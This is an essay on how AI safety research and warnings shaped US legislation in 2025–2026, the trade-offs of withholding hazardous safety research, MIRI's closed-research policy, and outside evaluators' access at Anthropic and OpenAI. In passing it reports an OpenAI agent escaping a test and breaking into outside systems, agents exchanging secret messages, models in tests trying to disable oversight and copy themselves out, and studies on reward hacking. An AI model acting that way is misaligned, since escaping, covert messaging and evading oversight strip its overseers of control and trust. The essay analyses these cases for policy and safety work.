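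*AI 2027* reached the White House within two months of its publication. In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, and Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. He didn't commit to a pause, and the administration went on trying to stop states from regulating AI.

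*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the change in the administration's attitude to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Mythos thus seems to have influenced officials more than the forecast *AI 2027* had in the year it had been available to them. *AI 2027* may have helped them see sooner why Mythos mattered, but nobody has tested that.

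*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, came out from a commercial publisher in September 2025, at about $30 for the hardback. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had by then turned from closed research to public communication. They argue that a superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and that countries should agree not to build one. The book had a large press campaign and became a *New York Times* bestseller.

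Charging for research usually loses readers, but a book can reach more people than a free report that nobody promotes. Publishers and bookshops have a financial reason to promote a book, and newspapers review books far more often than preprints. The authors also put long answers to objections online for free.

There is little evidence that serving officials acted on the book. Several former officials endorsed it, including Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre. Shanahan thought the proposals deserved serious consideration but doubted that AI was on course to cause extinction. Publishers ask for such endorsements, so they are weak evidence of what people in office were reading.

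On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced that they would introduce a bill with similar aims. It would permanently ban superintelligence, temporarily pause advanced AI development and push for international agreements. The announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, doesn't mention the book. The idea could also have come from an October 2025 public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, or from several other places.

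### One resignation

Five days after that announcement, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months there. Coxon wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before 2030. The post had over 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. The Center for AI Safety wrote in a headline in its *AI Safety Newsletter* that the resignation "Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye".

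Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action within three days. Rozen reported for Reuters that the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings from AI company staff and included lawmakers who seldom join debates about AI. None of the four publications had produced a similar reaction in Congress so quickly.

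Coxon had no new research to report, and more senior people had given similar warnings. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026), Lichtenberg compares Coxon's post with two earlier ones. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about one million in its first two days. Leike complained that OpenAI was neglecting safety, whereas Coxon wrote that everyone might die, so Lichtenberg overstates the likeness in calling their posts nearly identical. Coxon's plainer language could explain some of the difference in reach.

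Lichtenberg's explanation is that the public had turned against data centres, which made people readier to hear bad news about AI. But opinion was already turning when Sharma resigned. A more important change came in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into several outside systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. The incident made warnings about losing control of AI easier to believe.

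Luck probably mattered too. Lichtenberg also describes cascades, in which people come to accept a claim because they keep seeing others repeat it. A small accident, such as which account shares a post first, can start a cascade, whether the claim is true or false. If luck did matter, another researcher who resigned in the same way might not get the same audience.

### Did the resignation change the bills?

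Some accounts give Coxon too much credit. LaCasse (2026), citing Semafor, wrote in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated a bill by Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune. But the Semafor article, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026), described the bill as already in the works. Whitford (2026) reported in *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor* that Klobuchar had said on July 30 that she and Thune would advance it straight after the August recess. At about the same time, Thune had told Reuters that work on it had been going on "for quite a while".

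Senator Mark Warner also introduced a bill on testing advanced models on July 21, the day OpenAI admitted that its agent was responsible for the Hugging Face attack, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Drafting a bill takes more than a day, so work on it must have started earlier, and the incident can't have been the original reason for it.

The attention didn't bring quick votes. Republican leaders showed little urgency, and the House was due to meet on only four more days before the November election. Saxena noted on September 17 that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

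By December the proposals had become stricter. Earlier in the year, a federal draft called the Great American AI Act would have stopped states from regulating AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Stan (2026) reported on September 14, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that the Senate negotiators' draft would also have overridden state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the three leading bills on December 4, in *The strongest AI bills yet*, and found that none would override stronger state laws. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and one, the SAFE AI Act, would also let it limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities.

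The resignation may have contributed to this, but so may the July incidents and the midterm elections, in which Democrats won control of Congress. None of the three bills is law, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, co-led another of the bills, the FRONTIER Act, in its original form but has not formally joined the revised version.

LaCasse reports that Newsom signed two California bills in this period, SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a system of outside bodies to assess AI models and a register of AI auditors. The legislature's session ended on August 31, so it had passed both bills before Coxon resigned.

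### What the sponsors name as their sources

Bills rarely have references, so sponsors' announcements are a better guide to where the ideas came from. The clearest case is the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would have federal evaluators track how much AI systems do AI research by themselves. The announcement from Rep. George Whitesides' office, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, describes the bill as a direct response to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support developing tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. No one has shown as close a link between the 2023 statement and a bill. But the bill would only measure the trend, not slow it, and its announcement also relies heavily on the July escape.

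Several other sponsors cited sources for their bills but named no research papers. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) cites two incidents and a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed way to shut systems down. Sanders and Casar cite incidents and AI companies' past promises to stop if their models became too dangerous. Senator Adam Schiff, who sponsors the third of the leading bills, the MONITOR Act, mentions four years of learning from experts, companies and researchers in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). In a release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters thanked unnamed researchers for their input on the FRONTIER Act.

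Research still influenced some of what lawmakers wrote. Lieu's announcement includes a supporter's remark that models in controlled tests had tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, had reported such behaviour in December 2024, but the supporter named no source. SB 813's system of state-approved private assessors closely resembles a proposal in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, a 2019 paper by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield. The resemblance doesn't prove that the bill came from their paper, but if it did, a count of policy citations would probably miss the link.

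Events and research are also harder to separate than the story of the resignation suggests. Sanders and Casar quoted secret messages between OpenAI's agents, which the public knew about only because investigators had found them. Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton were due to brief lawmakers the week after Coxon's post. An incident inside a company can't influence a legislature until somebody works out what happened and tells people. Researchers who do that quickly and clearly may have more effect on policy than those who publish a general argument when little is happening.

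### Do ties to AI companies help or hurt?

Company researchers have seen models that nobody outside their companies can test, but their employers profit when people think those models are powerful. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports critics' view that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and get rules that favour big companies. The three reporters spent months talking to dozens of people inside the companies and thought the alarm was real.

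Coxon had an answer to the critics, having left two months before any Anthropic shares would have vested. Giving up that money is good evidence of sincerity, though not of being right. A senior House Democrat still told Solender that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

A company's support for regulation can count for less once its details are public. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. In talks on the Klobuchar bill, Anthropic had pushed for public disclosure of risks but objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek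 injunctions, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, relaying a Punchbowl report. Officials who know this may reasonably trust Anthropic's measurements of its models more than its advice on how to regulate them.

The best experimental evidence on how funding affects trust in research comes from medicine. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials and randomly varied the funder named on each. The odds that doctors would be willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when the named funder was a drug company as when it was the government. Doctors discounted rigorous company-funded trials as much as weak ones.

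Legislators might discount AI companies' research in the same way, at least when it reports that a model is safe. They have less reason to discount a warning, because a company that calls its own product dangerous seems to be speaking against its interests, though critics who think the warnings are advertising would disagree. An experiment could settle part of this by showing officials the same finding attributed to a company, a university or a government institute.

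### Advocates and their critics

Some critics object to the organisations that bring safety research to officials. They worry that a few donors can decide which experts lawmakers hear from, and that those experts share one view of which risks matter. In 2023 *Politico* reported that a fellowship programme with money from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, was paying for AI advisers in congressional offices. AI ethics researchers also argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators.

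Defenders reply that outside fellowships have supplied Congress with scientists for decades, and that without them offices would depend more on company lobbyists, who have far more money. They can also point to a wide range of allies. In September, ARI (2026) sent Senate leaders a letter signed by groups including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, as well as AI safety groups. The signatories asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and no weakening of state laws, which are rules most AI companies would not choose for themselves.

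Even strict rules can protect large companies if small competitors can't afford to comply, so whether safety advocacy helps incumbents depends on the details of each bill. The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July applied only to developers that spend heavily on AI research. A supporter quoted by Obernolte's office said this would spare smaller companies. The critics' concern about donors is harder to answer, since a well-drafted bill can still come from a narrow group of advisers. Disclosure would help, and officials could also consult people who disagree with the fellows on their staff.

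## When does withholding safety research help, and what does it cost?

The 2023 statement, *AI 2027* and the MIRI book were written to reach as many readers as possible, but some safety researchers have reason to want fewer readers. A paper on how a model's safeguards fail can help an engineer repair them, but it can also help someone break them. Research that makes a model easier to control may also make it more useful, and so speed up the development that worried the researchers.

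### Kinds of hazard

In *Information Hazards* (2011), Nick Bostrom classified the risks of sharing information partly by what is shared. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard can arise without them, because learning that something is possible tells people where to look. An attention hazard comes from pointing people to something already public. Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote in 1999 that his group noticed biological weapons only after its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

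Cutting the working examples from a paper on breaking safeguards therefore addresses the data hazard but not the idea hazard. Similarly, an old attack may be safe to describe in a technical paper but a bad subject for a press release.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom judged that openness about safety techniques is plausibly good for both present and future generations. He worried more about openness on source code, science and perhaps capabilities, because it could help competitors catch up with the leading developer, who would then have less time to spend on safety. The decision to publish is harder when a finding advances both safety and capabilities. Training on human feedback, for example, improved both oversight and chatbots.

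### A test for a single finding

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked when publication helps attackers more than defenders. The answer depends on whether attackers would have had the knowledge anyway, whether they can use it, whether defenders can find a fix, and how hard it is to get the fix to everyone who needs it.

Publishing a software flaw often favours defenders, because the vendor can write a patch and send it to millions of computers. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against assuming that their field works the same way. A faked voice exploits people's trust in what they hear, which no software patch can fix. Flaws in language models fall between these cases, because a company can update a model that it runs on its own servers but can't recall one that people have already downloaded.

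These considerations can be turned into a rough test. Let B be the value per month of the protective use that defenders make of a finding, and H the harm per month from attackers who use it. If publication gives the finding to defenders d months sooner than they would otherwise have had it, and to attackers a months sooner, then publishing does more good than harm when

B × d > H × a

Suppose that B is 2 and H is 5, in arbitrary units, and that defenders would take 12 months to find the flaw themselves. The table compares two guesses about the attackers and adds a third option, telling only the affected companies. For that option, we assume that those companies can provide 80% of the protection and that there is a 10% chance the finding leaks to attackers immediately.

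| Case | Protection gained | Harm added | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish; attackers would find it in 3 months | 24 | 15 | +9 |
| Publish; attackers would find it in 12 months | 24 | 60 | −36 |
| Tell only the companies; attackers would find it in 12 months | 19.2 | 6 | +13.2 |

The same finding can be worth publishing or withholding, depending on how soon attackers would rediscover it. If attackers and defenders would rediscover it at the same time, the better choice stays the same but matters less, because withholding a result that everyone will have in a month can't do much good or harm.

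Nobody knows these quantities well. The best data on rediscovery come from software. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws are found again by someone else within a year. A RAND study from the same year put the figure at about 6% for a private collection of secret flaws. Both predate AI systems that can search code for flaws, which have probably made rediscovery much faster. Machine learning results can also be copied quickly. OpenAI held back the largest version of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 for fear of misuse. Two computer science graduates posted a replica that August, and OpenAI released the original in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

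If researchers tell only the companies, the companies may do nothing, a risk the table leaves out. In a 2010 study of software vendors, Arora and colleagues estimated that public disclosure made a vendor about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Security researchers therefore often give a vendor a deadline, such as 90 days, and then publish whether or not there is a fix. The same arrangement could work for a flaw in a model's safeguards, but not for a general insight that makes all models more capable, since there is no fix to wait for.

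A finding that would be harmful to publish is more likely to be released when several teams have it and each decides alone. If each of five teams has an independent 20% chance of wrongly thinking publication safe, the chance that at least one publishes is 67% (1 − 0.8^5). Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. Teams therefore have reason to consult each other before publishing, and to give weight to the others' reluctance. But if five teams already have the finding, attackers may soon have it too, so there is less to gain from withholding it.

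### When the reader is a model

Published safety research could also affect how AI models behave, even if no attacker uses it. AI companies train models on text from the internet, which includes a lot of writing about how AI systems might deceive people. Some researchers worry that models will learn to act the way this writing describes.

Some experimental evidence now supports this. In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), researchers working with Anthropic further trained models on invented documents about Claude, the company's model. Documents describing Claude as prone to reward hacking made the models more prone to it, and documents describing the opposite made them less so. Standard training afterwards removed the most severe behaviour, but not every subtler effect.

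*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) trained fairly small models (6.9 billion parameters) from scratch on different mixtures of text. Models given extra documents about misbehaving AI chose misaligned actions more often in test questions, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

Both teams wrote documents for their experiments and trained the models on far more of them than ordinary web text would contain, so the results don't show that one more safety paper changes anything. The results also suggest a remedy that doesn't require secrecy, since developers can filter some documents out of the training data or add better ones. Authors can also mark their pages for exclusion, though this works only if developers respect the mark. For most papers, losing human readers would do much more harm than any effect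 on a model.

### MIRI's closed research

In November 2018 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, announced that MIRI would keep most results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific safety benefit. According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, MIRI was the first prominent research organisation to end its practice of publishing all its findings openly.

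MIRI meant the research to produce what it called deconfusion, or concepts clear enough to reason about advanced AI without talking nonsense. One new project looked for an alternative to gradient descent, the process of small adjustments by which today's models learn. MIRI hoped to find a method whose results people could understand and direct from the start.

Soares used two comparisons to explain the fear of speeding up AI. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower bound. It makes the answer more trustworthy but no faster to compute, so an insight of that kind would be safe to publish. But probability theory helped researchers invent machine learning, and Soares thought it very hard to predict which kind a new insight would be. Soares acknowledged that this risk mattered less if deep learning was already close to human-level AI, because MIRI's theory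 would then come too late to affect it.

Another reason for MIRI's policy was to help its researchers think freely. They said they had been avoiding ideas that might prove dangerous to share, and that they thought more freely in closed retreats. These are self-reports, and retreats differ from normal working weeks in other ways that could explain the effect. Researchers can also develop an idea in private and decide later whether to publish it, so this argument supports delaying publication but not a presumption against it.

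Soares's remaining reasons were that writing for outsiders is slow and that they probably wouldn't get much from half-formed ideas. Soares compared such ideas to Michael Faraday's hundreds of pages of notes on electricity and magnetism, which were of little use to most scientists until James Clerk Maxwell reduced them to a few equations. But Maxwell could do that only because he had access to Faraday's work.

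MIRI expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. Recruiting researchers, getting scientific feedback and persuading donors would be harder, and other people might waste time rediscovering its results. The policy had exceptions. Evan Hubinger, now at Anthropic, joined MIRI about a year later on the understanding that his own research would stay public by default.

Outsiders complained that they couldn't judge the work. Years later, one critic on a forum for donors was still asking for a list of MIRI's outputs and what they had cost. For projects too dangerous to describe, the critic suggested listing only the hours spent, the general type of project and whether it was still going. A MIRI employee replied that people made too much of the secrecy, and that MIRI avoided such lists mainly to stay free to try unusual things. The employee also said that the research push had been the right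 bet, although it produced essentially nothing.

Soares had already written in December 2020 that the push had "largely failed". In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would probably prioritize policy and communication over research. Its reasons were that alignment research was moving too slowly to prevent a catastrophe and that the public and officials had become more willing to listen since the release of ChatGPT.

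No comparison shows that secrecy ruined MIRI's research. MIRI had chosen an extremely hard problem, and open research on it might have failed too. There is also no evidence that the secrecy policy prevented any harm. AI progressed rapidly through deep learning anyway, and ideas that didn't work may not have been worth hiding.

It seems clear that outsiders learned little from the failure. A published account of what MIRI tried, and why it didn't work, could have saved others from repeating it. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the experiment would be useful if only because it "generates data for the community" about the consequences. The experiment generated very little data, because the policy hid most of the results needed to evaluate it.

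### What restrictions cost other researchers

Genetics provides better evidence on the downsides of withholding research, because access to some research materials changed while access to similar ones did not. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont held the rights to two kinds of genetically engineered mice. It wanted academic laboratories to limit their sharing of the mice and give it a claim on later discoveries. The US National Institutes of Health negotiated agreements in 1998 and 1999 that removed most of these conditions for academics.

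In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) compared later research that built on these mice with research on other engineered mice that the agreements didn't cover. Openness brought in new researchers and led to a wider range of research directions. It also didn't reduce the number of new engineered mice, though we would expect a drop if scientists had needed exclusive rights to motivate them.

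*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Heidi Williams, 2013) estimates that the company Celera's restrictions on its data about human genes reduced later research and product development on those genes by 20% to 30%. Celera was competing with a public project to sequence human genes. When Celera sequenced a gene first, it controlled its data on that gene until the public project sequenced the gene too, at most two years later. Until then, academics could look at the data but not pass them on, and companies had to pay to use them commercially.

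The public project may have sequenced the most interesting genes first, so Williams also followed the same genes over time. Research on them increased once they became free, but they still hadn't caught up by 2009, years after the restrictions ended. A temporary restriction can have lasting effects because researchers who start on an open topic tend to stay there.

Not every form of control has this effect. In a later study, Sampat and Williams found that gene patents had no clear effect on follow-on research. One possible reason is that a patent must describe the invention publicly, so other scientists can still learn from it. The wartime book programme, which made German science books cheaper, also suggests that access to the information matters.

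During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered about 11,000 applicants to keep their inventions secret. Daniel Gross found that the orders seem to have kept the technology out of public view, but that they also hindered commercial use and later inventions.

Completely withholding AI safety research would probably reduce follow-on work by more than 20% to 30%, because Celera's data were still available to most academics. But a gene sequence or a mouse is ready to use, whereas an unfinished idea may, as Soares argued, be useful to almost nobody. These studies also count any follow-on research as a gain. If a finding mainly helps people build dangerous systems, its authors want less follow-on research. The result on new researchers carries over best to AI safety, because an author who shares work only with chosen colleagues can't choose people who don't yet know they are interested.

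### Showing the evidence to a few outsiders

AI companies now compromise by showing their safety evidence to a few outside experts, who then publish their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Only the first kind is an information hazard. Keeping a training method from competitors may slow a race, but it also protects profits, and readers can't tell which reason explains a given omission.

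Much of this work has gone to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had given the reviewers unpublished material. They found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no", and that the survey was too small and too vague to show much. They still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because METR's own tests had shown the model's limits. With only Anthropic's evidence, they would probably have disagreed.

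In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR whether Anthropic's models might cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims of their own. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models weren't capable enough rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

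The reviewers had read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. Those examples made them think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, so the public learned of the reviewers' conclusion. Without the examples, though, the public can't judge how much weaker the monitoring was.

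In November METR published two more documents about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In the other document, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

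*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its work a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that "we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public sentence left out most of this uncertainty, though it wasn't false.

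### Who decides what the assessors can publish?

The terms of these arrangements vary, and they have become more generous to METR. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six of METR's staff access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

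OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce has described its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo Research has described its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

| Assessment | Access | What the company can stop |
|---|---|---|
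| METR's October review of Anthropic | The internal risk report only | Could veto or redact the review |
| METR inside Anthropic | Six staff, with access like an employee's | Can require narrow redactions |
| Transluce inside OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests | Can request redactions and bar results on internal-only models |
| Apollo Research inside OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

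The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could matter a great deal, because a company's newest and most capable systems are usually internal at first and can cause harm before anyone outside uses them. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody other than the company's managers will see them. But committee members can't discuss the findings publicly with outside experts.

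Neither METR's autumn assessment nor Transluce's pilot involves payment from the company, apart from computing costs and similar support. The assessors have also won the right to describe the limits of their assessments. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. METR could say whether its findings depended on redacted material. Readers still lack the missing evidence, but they can use these disclosures to judge when to be careful.

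Apollo's right to explain the limits on its access soon proved useful. In early December its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the audit's scope as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. According to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026), the limits could prevent Apollo from determining whether the models can act against users, or whether the safeguards would detect this.

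Others had already complained about the programme. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the pilot falls far short of that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but points out that nobody had forced OpenAI to let in any credible critics.

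### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside assessors depend on a company's staff to tell them what to look for, because they won't know to ask for a worrying test result they have never heard of. This dependence is partly why a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 attracted so much attention.

According to the Associated Press, OpenAI announced on October 9 that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said that an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

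The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how it was done. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public record doesn't settle who is right. The researchers may have broken a reasonable rule, and OpenAI may also have enforced it more strictly than it would have in a less embarrassing case. Either way, employees who aren't sure what they may tell an assessor now have a strong reason to say less. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors, published five weeks later, have a section on discussions with employees. Clear written permission to answer an assessor's questions would help, particularly if someone outside the company's management handled any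 complaint.

### Can a few readers replace many?

Expert reviewers with access to internal documents can make checks that the public can't. METR's reviewers compared Anthropic's public statements with its internal writing and found important differences. They also know how tests of AI models go wrong, which most readers don't.

Their independence is harder to establish. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, notes that METR acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some company staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can take back whatever authority it gives METR. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared the arrangement to bank supervision when he proposed it, although a bank can't ask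 its supervisors to leave.

METR's criticisms are evidence that it doesn't simply protect Anthropic. But in all three of its 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR agreed with the company's main conclusion that the risk was low, while finding fault with the evidence for it. That judgement may well be correct, though outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it is correct or lenient because they can't see what it rests on.

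A deeper objection, from Cotra's (2026) *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that it's too early to talk about auditing because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Financial auditors check accounts against rules that their profession worked out publicly over a long time, but safety evaluators are still developing theirs. Other researchers can't improve a method, or show that it fails, if they see only the evaluation's conclusion.

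Public scrutiny also brings in people nobody would have thought to invite. No company choosing a panel of six would have picked the blog commenter who found the missing list of tweeted articles. The engineered mice attracted new researchers in much the same way.

A few trusted readers are therefore a good substitute for the public when the details are dangerous, but a poor one when they are only embarrassing or commercially valuable. Readers currently can't tell from a redaction which of these reasons applies. Assessors could label each redaction with its reason and say whether it affected their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, already does something close to the second, stating that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

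Companies could also set a date for releasing commercial details, which lose most of their value to competitors within a year or two as newer models replace old ones. The evidence from Celera's genes suggests that even a delay of that length does some harm, but much less than never publishing.
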